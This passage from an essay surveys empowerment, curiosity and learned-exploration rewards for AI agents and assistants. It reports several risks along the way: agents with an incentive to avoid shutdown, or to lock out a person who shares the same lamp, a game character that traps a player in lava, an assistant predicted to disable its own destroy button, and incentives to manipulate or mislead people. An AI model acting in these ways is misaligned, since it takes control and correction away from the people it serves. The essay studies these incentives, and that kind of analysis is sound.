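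The two measures can also give different results for useless options, which count in full towards empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Seven switches unrelated to those goals give the person 9 bits of empowerment, while controls that can achieve any of the four goals give only 3.70 bits. The switches would add nothing to Turner and colleagues' measure if it averaged over the four goals alone, but they would add to it if it included a goal for every arrangement of the switches.

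Shutdown reduces empowerment to zero, so an agent that chooses each move by computing its empowerment has a direct reason to avoid being shut down. It is less clear what a policy trained on an empowerment bonus would pursue. It might learn only a habit of heading for the middle of rooms, which usually brings control, without acquiring a desire for control.

### Agents that share a world

Suppose an agent and a person each have a switch that changes the state of the same lamp. If the person flips hers at random half the time, nothing the agent does affects the chance that the lamp ends up on, so the agent's empowerment is zero. Locking her out of the room raises it to 1 bit. The agent has a reason to do this even without hostility, because her flips only add noise. If it could predict them, it would have the full bit without locking her out. An agent can also increase its empowerment in ways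 that help others, such as by building a bridge they can use.

Coupled empowerment makes the effect on others part of what an agent maximises. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used it to control a character in a dungeon game:

score = *a* × own empowerment + *b* × player's empowerment + *c* × transfer empowerment

Transfer empowerment measures how much the character's actions can affect what the player perceives, so rewarding it encourages the character to stay where it can influence the player. A positive *b* makes the character supportive, as in the group's earlier work on companions, and a negative *b* makes it hostile. The default values are 0.5 for *a*, −0.5 for *b* and 0.1 for *c*.

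On a platform surrounded by lava, a hostile character that could push shoved the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When the researchers also let the character heal the player, it still did this, then healed the player just enough to keep them alive but too weak to return. Control over the player added to the character's own empowerment. When the researchers lowered *a*, the character let the player die.

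In another test, the player and the character could recover health only on a single tile. When the character's health was low, it occupied the tile, pushing the player off if necessary. The score also rewarded the character for reducing the player's options, so the test doesn't show that a reward for its own empowerment would have been enough to produce this behavior. The study was qualitative, and the character assumed that the player acted at random. Turner and colleagues say that we don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

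### Does curiosity carry a similar risk?

Rewards for curiosity and empowerment can favour opposite actions. While a vase is intact, an agent can leave it or break it, which gives 1 bit of empowerment. Breaking the vase removes that choice, so an empowerment reward favours leaving it intact. A curiosity reward such as a count bonus favours breaking it, because the familiar room with the intact vase gives very little bonus, while the room with the broken vase gives the full bonus the first time.

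A curious agent may also have a reason to protect itself. Suppose an experiment gives a bonus of 5 but destroys the agent, which would otherwise earn 0.1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lost bonuses are worth 9.9, so the agent does better by refusing. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth only 0.9, so it does better by going ahead. Neither calculation includes harm to people. Even a far-sighted agent has to recognise the danger in advance, because it can't learn from being destroyed the way agents in games learn from dying thousands of times.

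Curiosity can make power useful as well. An agent that has learned everything it can in one room must leave to learn more, and later it may need better instruments or more computing time. Learning also increases an agent's power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five end states, some of them hard to find. With random rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it can reach three of the end states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five. An agent can therefore have a reason to explore even without a curiosity bonus.

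Exploration also affects what training can make an agent do. Turner and Tadepalli point out that rewarding items in later rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* has no effect on an agent that never finds its way out of the first room. They expect better explorers, such as Go-Explore, to be easier to redirect. A curiosity bonus might therefore help an agent discover how to gain power that it later uses for another purpose.

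How long the risk lasts depends on the kind of curiosity. Curiosity about a single question ends when the question is answered, but a desire for novelty lasts as long as there is something new to see. An agent absorbed in a television showing random static has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging the television, even if it wants nothing else.

These works contain little evidence from realistic settings. Turner and colleagues offer proofs, as do Krakovna and Kramar, while Guckelsberger and colleagues observed a character in a small game. Song and colleagues' language-model agents were not rewarded for empowerment, so a high empowerment score is not evidence that an agent wanted control.

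### Limiting the reward, or the power

A designer can make the bonus small or let it fade. But a small bonus that continues forever can add up to more than the reward for a task that ends, and a bonus that fades too early stops helping the agent explore. The agent may also keep behavior it learned from the bonus, as Pathak and colleagues' *Mario* agent did. Neither shrinking the bonus nor letting it fade removes the reasons to seek power as a means to some other goal.

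The reward could also be capped, for instance by counting empowerment only up to 4 bits, which an agent has when it can choose among 16 outcomes. More options then add nothing directly, but they still protect the agent against losing some. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone will remove half of the agent's options. With 16 options its expected reward is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9, and with 32 it is certain of 4. The cap therefore reduces the benefit of extra options without eliminating it. Penalizing any surplus as well would remove the reason to hoard, but could lead the agent to destroy things just to have fewer options.

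A penalty on gaining power discourages an agent from seeking power, whether for its own sake or as a means. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and loses 0.2 for each bit of empowerment it gains. Unlocking the kitchen doubles its options, so it loses 0.2, but the coffee is worth more than that and it unlocks the door. It would also multiply its options by sixteen, losing 0.8, if that were the only way to get the coffee. A penalty of 0.3 per bit would prevent this, but would also stop the robot from unlocking the kitchen for any task worth less than 0.3. The penalty would also discourage learning, since learning how to do things increases what an agent can achieve.

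The penalty also depends on how the designer measures power. A measure that covers only the next few steps would leave out money saved for next year, and a measure based on average success depends on which goals it includes. A designer could instead have a person check what the agent is doing when its estimated empowerment rises. This would cause some false alarms, since Song and colleagues' estimates also rose when models merely got a variety of error messages.

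## Maximising human empowerment as a stand-in for respecting autonomy

An agent's reward can also depend on how much control someone else has. Guckelsberger and colleagues' dungeon character became supportive when its score rose with the player's empowerment, and several researchers have proposed giving a similar reward to assistants that work with people. An assistant often doesn't know what a person wants, and acting on a wrong guess can be worse than doing nothing. But if it keeps many of the person's options open, one of them will probably be what the person wants. Doing so also leaves the choice to the person, which is part of what we ordinarily mean by respecting autonomy.

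*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes empowerment as a practical substitute for Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots, which require a robot not to harm people or let them come to harm, to obey them, and to protect itself. A robot can't follow the first law without knowing what counts as harm. But an injured person can usually do less than a healthy one, so a robot that keeps its human partner's empowerment high has a reason to prevent injuries even if it has no concept of injury. Salge and Polani also interpret self-protection and responding to people's actions in terms of empowerment. Their approach doesn't require robots to understand language or social conventions, but the paper's scenarios are only proofs of principle.

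### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares this approach with the usual one, in which the assistant tries to infer the person's goal. In its opening example, a robot controls four doors and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals mistakenly picks B and opens only that door. A robot that increases the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A and D closed because opening them wouldn't increase the person's empowerment further. A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C.

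Their assistant's reward has two parts:

reward = ordinary reward + *c* × the person's empowerment

The ordinary reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and the designer sets the weight *c*. In a grid world, a simulated person headed for a goal but couldn't move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. In the harder of two set-ups, the person started in the middle of the grid with blocks on all four sides:

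| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference usually failed because the assistant moved a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, so neither moved again. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment would clear the block. But it took nearly twice as many steps as an assistant with a short, correct list of goals, so maximising empowerment is most useful when the designer can't supply such a list.

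Computing empowerment was too slow for training with real people, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute. Their program simulates random actions and measures how widely the final states vary. With this reward, an assistant learned to stabilise a simulated spacecraft, and the people flying it landed successfully more often. But noise can also raise the reward. Gusts of wind, for example, would scatter the final states even though they make the craft harder to control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the noise is uniform and weak compared with the effects of the actions.

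*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect such assistants to be useful. It proves that, under certain assumptions, maximising effective empowerment (the version based on actions actually taken) over a long enough horizon sets a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. The average is over possible goals, which can represent one person's unknown wishes or the different wishes of many people, so it can be high even if someone with an unusual goal does badly.

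### Writing only the obvious code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Coding assistants often suggest a long block that contains one wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues want the assistant to write the obvious parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

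They use predictability to find these choices. If the next few words are easy to guess, typing them has little influence on how the program turns out, so the programmer has little empowerment at that point. The training procedure cuts an existing program at a random place and asks a language model how probable the following tokens are. It trains the assistant to write the longest continuation for which:

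−log₂(probability of the continuation) < η

The designer sets the threshold η. At η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above 0.80. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4. The first four together have a probability of about 0.88, while all five have only 0.35. The assistant therefore learns to write four tokens and stop.

The unpredictability of the programmer's next token sets an upper limit on their effective empowerment, so predictable text can't be an important choice by this measure. But unpredictable text may also be unimportant. The programmer might call a variable "total" or "sum" without caring which, even though the choice is hard to predict and affects the text that follows. The training also doesn't estimate what the programmer could do with the finished program.

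In simulations, a larger language model acted as the programmer on 554 contest problems. The trained assistants raised its success rate by an average of 192 percent over a baseline that had also been trained on the programmer's text. The same model had written the programs used to train the assistants, which could have made its choices unusually easy to predict. However, the method also achieved the highest success rate when a different model acted as the programmer.

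Eighteen people then tried the new assistant and an untrained one limited to suggestions of twenty tokens, without knowing which was which. Most of them (78 percent) expected to enjoy using the new assistant more. Participants accepted 8.08 percent of its suggestions, against 6.18 percent of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, so people accepted about 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other's. People benefited because it interrupted them less and was right more often. But an assistant that stopped when unsure would offer the same benefit, so the result doesn't show that people felt more in control.

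### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that channel capacity leaves out the main point of having power, which is being able to reach one's goals. They start from a set of possible goals, each of which is a set of states of the world. For each goal, the assistant estimates the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, discounted for delay. Call this probability C. The person's power is then:

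power = log₂(sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

The designer sets ζ, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The measure is therefore higher when a person's options are reliable.

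It also allows for human error, since the assistant estimates C from a model of how people behave. One such model predicts that someone will pick the item they want 88 percent of the time from a menu of two, 60 percent of the time from a menu of six and 28 percent of the time from a menu of twenty. Their power would be 0.63, 1.09 and 0.65 bits, so the assistant would offer about six items. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would keep adding more. If people give the wrong one of two commands 10 percent of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1 percent, the assistant would ask for confirmation once. This raises the discounted chance of the right result from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking again would lower it slightly.

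Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people in a way that protects those with the least. For example, if two people have 1 bit of power each and the parameter for inequality is 1, no increase in one person's power can compensate for reducing the other's to zero.

Heitzig and Potham also predict some less welcome behaviour. The assistant would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also mislead people about one another if accurate beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly. These predictions come from simple models and informal arguments. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) reports a test of an earlier version in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a person and a goal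 unknown to the robot. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

### Influence without success

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this measure to empowerment through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. They prove that, under certain assumptions:

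floor set by success ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actions ≤ empowerment

The lower bound on goal revelation rises with the person's power in Heitzig and Potham's sense. Suppose someone has one of two equally likely goals and reaches whichever one they have 90 percent of the time. An observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever happened will be right at least 90 percent of the time, and a standard inequality then guarantees at least 0.53 bits of goal revelation.

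The guarantee doesn't hold in the other direction. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, and an assistant can give them one of three control panels. The first sets a lamp to any of 16 colours, which the person doesn't care about. The second has working buttons for tea and coffee. The third has the same buttons with their labels swapped, and the person chooses by the labels.

| Panel | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Person gets the drink they want |
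|---|---|---|---|
| 16 lamp colours | 4 bits | 0 bits | Never |
| Working buttons | 1 bit | 1 bit | Always |
| Swapped buttons | 1 bit | 1 bit | Never |

An assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the lamp. One that maximises goal revelation would reject the lamp but have no reason to prefer the working buttons to the swapped ones, because an observer who knows about the swap can still tell what the person wanted. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, swapping the buttons leaves goal revelation at 0.9 bits but cuts the success rate from 90 percent to zero. A person who discovered the swap could correct for it, so this failure matters most when people get only one try.

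The lamp doesn't refute Myers and colleagues' theorem, which depends on assumptions about which goals people might have. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the swapped buttons no credit for drinks the person wanted and didn't get. The lamp's score on this measure depends on the list of goals. If the designer lists each colour as a separate goal, the lamp again scores higher. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, but a designer could meet this requirement by treating all states without a drink as one goal.

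Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, and the inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8 percent of environments, and goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 percent. The test was favourable because every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was swapped. The mismatches were often small, since the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. The researchers disclose that Claude carried out the derivations and that other AI models helped to check them, but the two counterexamples are simple enough to verify by hand.

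### People the assistant isn't helping

Keeping one person's options open can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated grid worlds, each five squares by five. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

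| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner that the user never needed to reach. An assistant acting at random would sometimes free the bystander, so some of these losses come from failing to help rather than from interfering.

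The difference in the last row probably comes from how the assistants treat the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander because their movements get in the user's way. The empowerment assistant has less reason to do this because its calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, not because it has any concern for the bystander.

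Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment reward had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. Someone also still has to decide how much each person's empowerment should count.

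### What autonomy requires besides options

Philosophers usually think autonomy requires more than having many options. Joseph Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to live on. He can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing more important. Raz concluded that an autonomous life needs an adequate *range* of options, and that the number of trivial ones doesn't matter. The man in the pit is in much the same position as the person with the lamp.

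On accounts like Harry Frankfurt's and Gerald Dworkin's, autonomy also depends on whether people endorse, on reflection, the desires that move them. Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't. A measure of options counts access to the drug and access to treatment in the same way, whichever the addict would endorse. Heitzig and Potham's model of behaviour could predict that he will fail to quit, but it would represent this as a limit on his ability, not as a conflict within him.

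Autonomy also requires freedom from manipulation. Suppose an assistant talks someone out of wanting to travel. The person could still catch a train if they tried, so their options are the same as before. An assistant rewarded for satisfying people's wishes might have a reason to do this, because modest wishes are easier to satisfy. An assistant that ignores actual wishes lacks that incentive, which is an advantage, but nothing in its reward discourages the manipulation. If its reward is *effective* empowerment, it could gain by influencing people to act in more varied ways. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising differences between what people believe about each other and what the assistant predicts, to discourage it from misleading them.

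People sometimes exercise their autonomy by giving up options. Someone who gambles too much may ask an assistant to block every betting site. An assistant that looks far enough ahead might agree, since gambling losses would leave the person with fewer options later. But then it would have the same reason to block the sites without being asked. A vow of poverty is harder to accommodate, because the person expects to have fewer options and wants to take the vow anyway. A defender can answer that the ability to bind oneself is also an option. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow goals about a whole course of events, such as never entering a room, which could include "never gamble again". Such a measure counts the ability to make a commitment, but the person's measured power may still fall once they have made it.

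People may also prefer not to be given an option. A patient might not want to be offered a choice between treatments, because they would then feel responsible for the result. Heitzig and Potham's assistant offers fewer options when people are likely to choose badly, which is a different reason from the patient's.

The capability approach, developed by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, comes closest to the proposal, and Heitzig and Potham cite it as an inspiration. A person's capabilities are the things they are really able to do and be. Sen distinguishes someone who fasts from someone who starves, because only the first could eat. Empowerment captures this distinction, since it counts options that people don't use. But Sen also holds that the value of people's freedom depends on whether they have reason to value their options. Nussbaum lists central capabilities, including bodily health and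 practical reason, and holds that having a lot of one can't make up for having too little of another.

Heitzig and Potham avoid such a list because it is hard to compile and would require the assistant to understand what the capabilities mean. Their measure therefore allows the trade-offs that Nussbaum rules out. It protects the least powerful person, but among one person's goals it favours whichever is already easier to reach. Suppose a patient has a 40 percent chance of learning to walk again and a 60 percent chance of getting a bed by the window. With ζ = 2, these contribute 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 to the sum inside the logarithm. Changing the chances to 10 and 90 percent raises the contribution to 0.82, so the assistant would count this as an improvement.

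### Caring about a person or about a quantity

The coding assistant is a poor candidate for caring about a programmer's autonomy. If its training gave it any desire, that desire would most literally be to finish predictable text. Heitzig and Potham's assistant is a better candidate, because it would compute people's power whenever it chose an action and could find new ways to increase that power. But a higher total of power would meet its objective, whether or not anyone got what they wanted.

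Suppose someone asks an assistant that maximises human empowerment to help them give away their money and enter a monastery. A friend might argue with them and then help, because this is what they want. The assistant may help because people can reach more of their possible goals when they can rely on it to obey, which gives it a reason to commit itself to following instructions. Without that commitment, it could have a reason to delay, since each step towards the monastery may reduce total human empowerment.

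The best defence of the proposal is that respect doesn't always require personal concern. A good librarian helps readers find whatever they ask for without needing to share or even know their plans, and many people would prefer this to a librarian with views about what is good for them. An assistant that knows nothing about someone's goals also can't act on them. In Du and colleagues' experiment, an assistant that tried to infer the person's goal from too long a list of possibilities left them stuck half the time.

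This reply is weaker once the person has said what they want, because an assistant that still treats every possible goal alike is ignoring them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant gives more weight to goals it thinks the person has, and updates these weights as it learns more. This would give it a reason to listen. But it could also raise its score by persuading the person to want things that are easy to get. The compromise could therefore bring back the incentive to manipulate people that ignoring their actual goals had removed.

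## Learned exploration and built-in bonuses: derived and basic appetites

An agent can have a reason to explore even if no part of its reward is for exploring, because what it discovers may help it get more reward later. To learn to explore for this reason, it needs a memory and tasks in which early discoveries are useful later. Such an agent can behave much like one with a curiosity bonus, but if it wants information at all, it may want it only as a means.

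### Two slot machines

Suppose an agent has two slot machines. One always pays 0.6. The other either pays 1 every time or never pays, with equal odds, and the agent doesn't know which. If the agent has one pull left, the unknown machine is worth 0.5 on average, so the known one is better. If it has ten pulls left, it can try the unknown machine once, stay if it pays and switch if it doesn't:

known machine throughout: 10 × 0.6 = 6

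unknown machine first: ½ × 10 + ½ × (9 × 0.6) = 7.7

Trying the unknown machine lowers the payment from the first pull by an average of 0.1, but the knowledge gained raises the total payment from the other nine by an average of 1.8. An agent that simply maximises its total payment should therefore explore when it has ten pulls left but not when it has one.

Researchers call these bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit". Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a neural network to solve them without telling it how to explore:

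1. The program draws a new task at random, such as a set of machines with unknown odds.

2. The agent plays the same task several times. It receives its previous action and reward as inputs, and its memory carries over from one attempt to the next.

3. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts.

4. The program clears the memory and draws another task.

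This is a form of meta-learning, in which training over many tasks teaches an agent how to learn. After training, the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts to each new task only through its memory.

With ten machines and 100 pulls, the trained network collected 83.5 payments on average, against 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a strategy that mathematicians designed for such problems. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9, below the Gittins index's 463.7. But a good score doesn't always require much deliberate exploration. With five machines and ten pulls, the network averaged 6.7 and a strategy that always chose the machine with the best record so far averaged 6.6.

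*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used a similar method on a task where the agent has to give up immediate reward to get useful information. The agent has five pulls to use on eleven machines. One of the first ten machines pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the machine that pays 5. On the first pull, the eleventh machine pays 0.55 on average and any other pays 1.4. But an agent that starts with the eleventh can then collect 5 four times, for an average total of 20.55, while one that tries the other machines in turn until it finds the best one averages 11. The trained agent pulled the eleventh machine once and then used the best machine for the remaining four pulls.

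Even without a curiosity bonus, the agent gave up immediate reward to get information. But the informative machine was always the eleventh, so the agent may have learned only to try that one first. Training also included a term that favoured varied actions, and its weight fell from 1 to 0 during training. This term presumably helped the agent discover that the eleventh machine was informative.

Learned exploration also depends on the training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of machines whose probabilities of paying out added up to 1, so a result from either machine gave information about both. These agents did well on similar pairs but did worse than other agents on machines with unrelated probabilities.

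### What learned exploration needs

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions for exploration to arise from task reward alone. The same task has to recur, the agent has to remember earlier attempts, and training has to credit early actions with later rewards. They tested this by fine-tuning a small language model to estimate the value of each action, then removing one condition at a time. The tasks were a bandit with three machines and a grid in which the agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes. In the table, 0 is the score of an agent acting at random and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the best strategy:

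| Version | Bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| A new task after every attempt | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Shortest memory tested | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| No credit for later attempts | Little change | 0.41 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that recurring tasks and memory are both necessary for learned exploration. But their scores measure whether exploration was useful, not whether it happened. If the slot machines' odds change after every pull, no strategy can beat chance, so even an agent that loved trying new machines would score about zero. An agent that forgets its results can't use them, however much it explores.

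The bandit result in the last row surprised Rentschler and Roberts, because the agent still seemed to explore when training gave it no credit for later attempts. They suggest that the model's estimates vary somewhat like random draws from the payments it treats as possible. A slot machine with an uncertain payout would then sometimes get the highest estimate, and the agent would try it. This resembles Thompson sampling, an older method that makes such draws by design. They acknowledge that they haven't established the mechanism theoretically. If they are right, an agent can gather information without having learned that information is useful and without any reward for gathering it.

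The researchers also supplied some of the exploration. The training data came from random actions, and the researchers filled the agent's memory with random experience before each test, so the agent didn't have to discover that varied experience helps.

### Language models with several attempts

Engineers usually train a language-model agent to succeed in a single attempt, which gives it little reason to use that attempt to learn about the task. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead gave the agent up to three attempts, stopping once it succeeded. After a failure, the agent writes a note on what went wrong, and it can read this note and the record of the attempt before trying again. The researchers made a success on the next attempt count 0.6 times as much as a success on the current one.

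The discount factor determines whether exploring is worthwhile. Suppose an agent can guess, with a 30 percent chance of success each time and nothing learned from failure, or it can use the first attempt to investigate and be certain to succeed on the second. With a discount factor of 0.6, investigating is worth 0.60 and guessing about 0.48. With a factor of 0.4, investigating is worth 0.40 and guessing 0.41. If only the first attempt counts, investigating is worth nothing.

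Agents trained this way had success rates 11 percentage points higher than conventionally trained ones on the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, 14 points higher on *Minesweeper* and 19 points higher on a simulated shopping site. Their attempts at *Minesweeper* were also more varied. But in *Sokoban* the agent can see the whole puzzle from the start, so the gain can't come from uncovering hidden parts of it. The agent may have learned to recover from mistakes, which isn't quite curiosity.

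Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested whether the skill carries over to new games. They trained models on five games, including *Hangman*, *Wordle* and *Blackjack*, rewarding them for the number of successes in three attempts, and then tested them on mazes and the code-breaking game *Mastermind*. A model with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2 on these unfamiliar games and did much better than a conventionally trained model, so it had evidently learned something more general than where to look in one game.

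Task reward doesn't always have this effect. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents a separate stage to explore before starting a task. In most cases, agents trained only on task success gained little or nothing from this stage, and some did worse. Agents also trained to explore made better use of it. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' results if conventional training gave the agents no practice in gathering information for later use.

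There is also some evidence that a bonus can be unnecessary. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) rewarded an agent for finding the right answer by searching documents. A second agent got an extra 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved. The first agent improved more, but a hardware problem stopped the second agent's training at step 700 of 1,000, so the comparison wasn't fair. Other designers still add an intrinsic term. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, penalises actions that bring no new informative observation, to stop agents from repeating themselves.

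### Searching for the best reward

Other designs use a search process to choose the agent's rewards. Singh and colleagues compare this to evolution. A *fitness function* scores an agent's whole life, for instance by how much it eats. The search then looks for the reward function that gives agents that learn from it the highest average fitness across many environments.

The search can select a reward for eating alone, and it will select a different reward only if agents with that reward end up eating more.

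In the first experiment, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid with a box in two of the corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one for a life of 10,000 steps rewarded eating and also gave a hungry agent a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box. It gave slightly negative rewards in all other states where the agent was hungry.

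In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function still favoured opening them, so the agent "played" with empty boxes. By the time food appeared, it already knew how to reach the boxes and open them. It also learned to run back and forth between the two boxes, while an agent with the best reward function based only on eating tended to wait beside one. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents neglected to eat.

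The second experiment used a bird on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird couldn't see it from anywhere else. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The bird planned with a model of the world that didn't account for which corridors the bird had just checked, so it kept predicting worms where the bird had found them before.

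The search could combine a reward for eating with a reward for doing something the bird hadn't done recently:

reward = *a* × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *b* × (1 − 1/*c*)

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. With the best weights, 0.147 for *a* and 0.989 for *b*, eating added 0.147 to the reward, and repeating an action after a gap of ten steps added 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89. Most of the bird's reward came from exploring, although its fitness depended only on eating.

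| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 60.5 |
| Best combination | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird usually got stuck where its model wrongly predicted food. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked, and had trained in many such worlds, might learn to search the corridors in turn to get the worms. So in this environment, a built-in bonus and a good memory could partly replace each other.

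Later work has searched for more complicated rewards. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to compute an agent's reward from its history, with the aim of increasing the task reward the agent collected over its lifetime. When an agent had to find a hidden goal in a set of rooms, the network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward going back to it. A fixed novelty bonus would have kept favouring exploration after the goal was found.

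*Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for short programs that compute a bonus. The search ran mainly in a simple grid world, but some of the programs it found also worked well for landing a simulated spacecraft and moving simulated robots. One trains a network to predict the agent's action from its current state and gives a bonus when the prediction changes sharply from one state to the next. If an agent acquired a desire from this bonus, the most literal candidate would be a desire to reach situations where it usually acts differently than in the previous one. The search selected this program because it helped agents explore, but that desire would not be a desire for knowledge.

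### Derived for whom?

Derived desires are instrumental, and basic desires are intrinsic. The reason for choosing a reward can differ from what the agent wants, as with a designer's bonus. The search kept the bird's exploration reward because it led to more worms, but the bird receives that reward whether or not it finds a worm. If the bird has a desire to explore, that desire is probably basic.

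Evolution may have favoured curiosity in animals because knowledge helped them find food and avoid danger, but a curious animal needn't be thinking about either. People similarly want sex without always wanting children. Singh and colleagues cite an argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that a creature with a perfect understanding of the world would do better in evolutionary terms if it cared only about its number of descendants, while a creature with limited understanding does better if it also cares about things that usually lead to descendants, such as eating and sex. Curiosity could be useful for the same reason.

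Agents like Wang and colleagues' are harder to classify, because we can compare their training to evolution or to an animal's lifetime. If training is like evolution, it may have produced an agent that seeks information for its own sake, as evolution seems to have done with us. If training is like a lifetime, the agent's interest in information is more like a rat's learned response to a tone that has regularly preceded food. Training resembles both in some ways, so the comparison can't settle how to classify the agent. We should instead ask whether the agent's exploration after training depends on its expecting the information to be useful.

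### Making information useless

One can test this by making the information useless. Rentschler and Roberts give the example of a child playing hide-and-seek who looks in unfamiliar places because doing so will help her win later rounds. If someone tells her that this is the last round and everyone has been found, she no longer has that reason to look. If she still wants to see what is behind the shed, she is probably curious about it.

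For the agent with two slot machines, the experimenter could replace the unknown machine before every pull with another whose type is again random. The agent could then learn nothing about the next pull from a result, and each try would still lower its reward by 0.1 on average. This loss matters because an agent with no interest in the information might still explore if doing so didn't reduce its reward. The experimenter should also keep the agent's weights fixed. Further training would discourage this exploration whatever the agent originally wanted, so we couldn't tell whether the agent stopped exploring because exploration had been a means or because training had removed a basic desire.

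| What the agent does | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Stops as soon as it can tell that the results are useless | It wanted information as a means |
| Carries on, but only with the same familiar action | It has a habit |
| Carries on, and pays to get the information in new ways | It wants information for its own sake |

The agent has to be able to tell that the information has become useless. A student who keeps revising for a cancelled exam because nobody has told them it is cancelled may have no interest in the subject. Similarly, an agent that has met only stable machines may keep exploring because it expects machines to be stable. An experimenter could explain the change to a language model, though the model might not understand or believe it.

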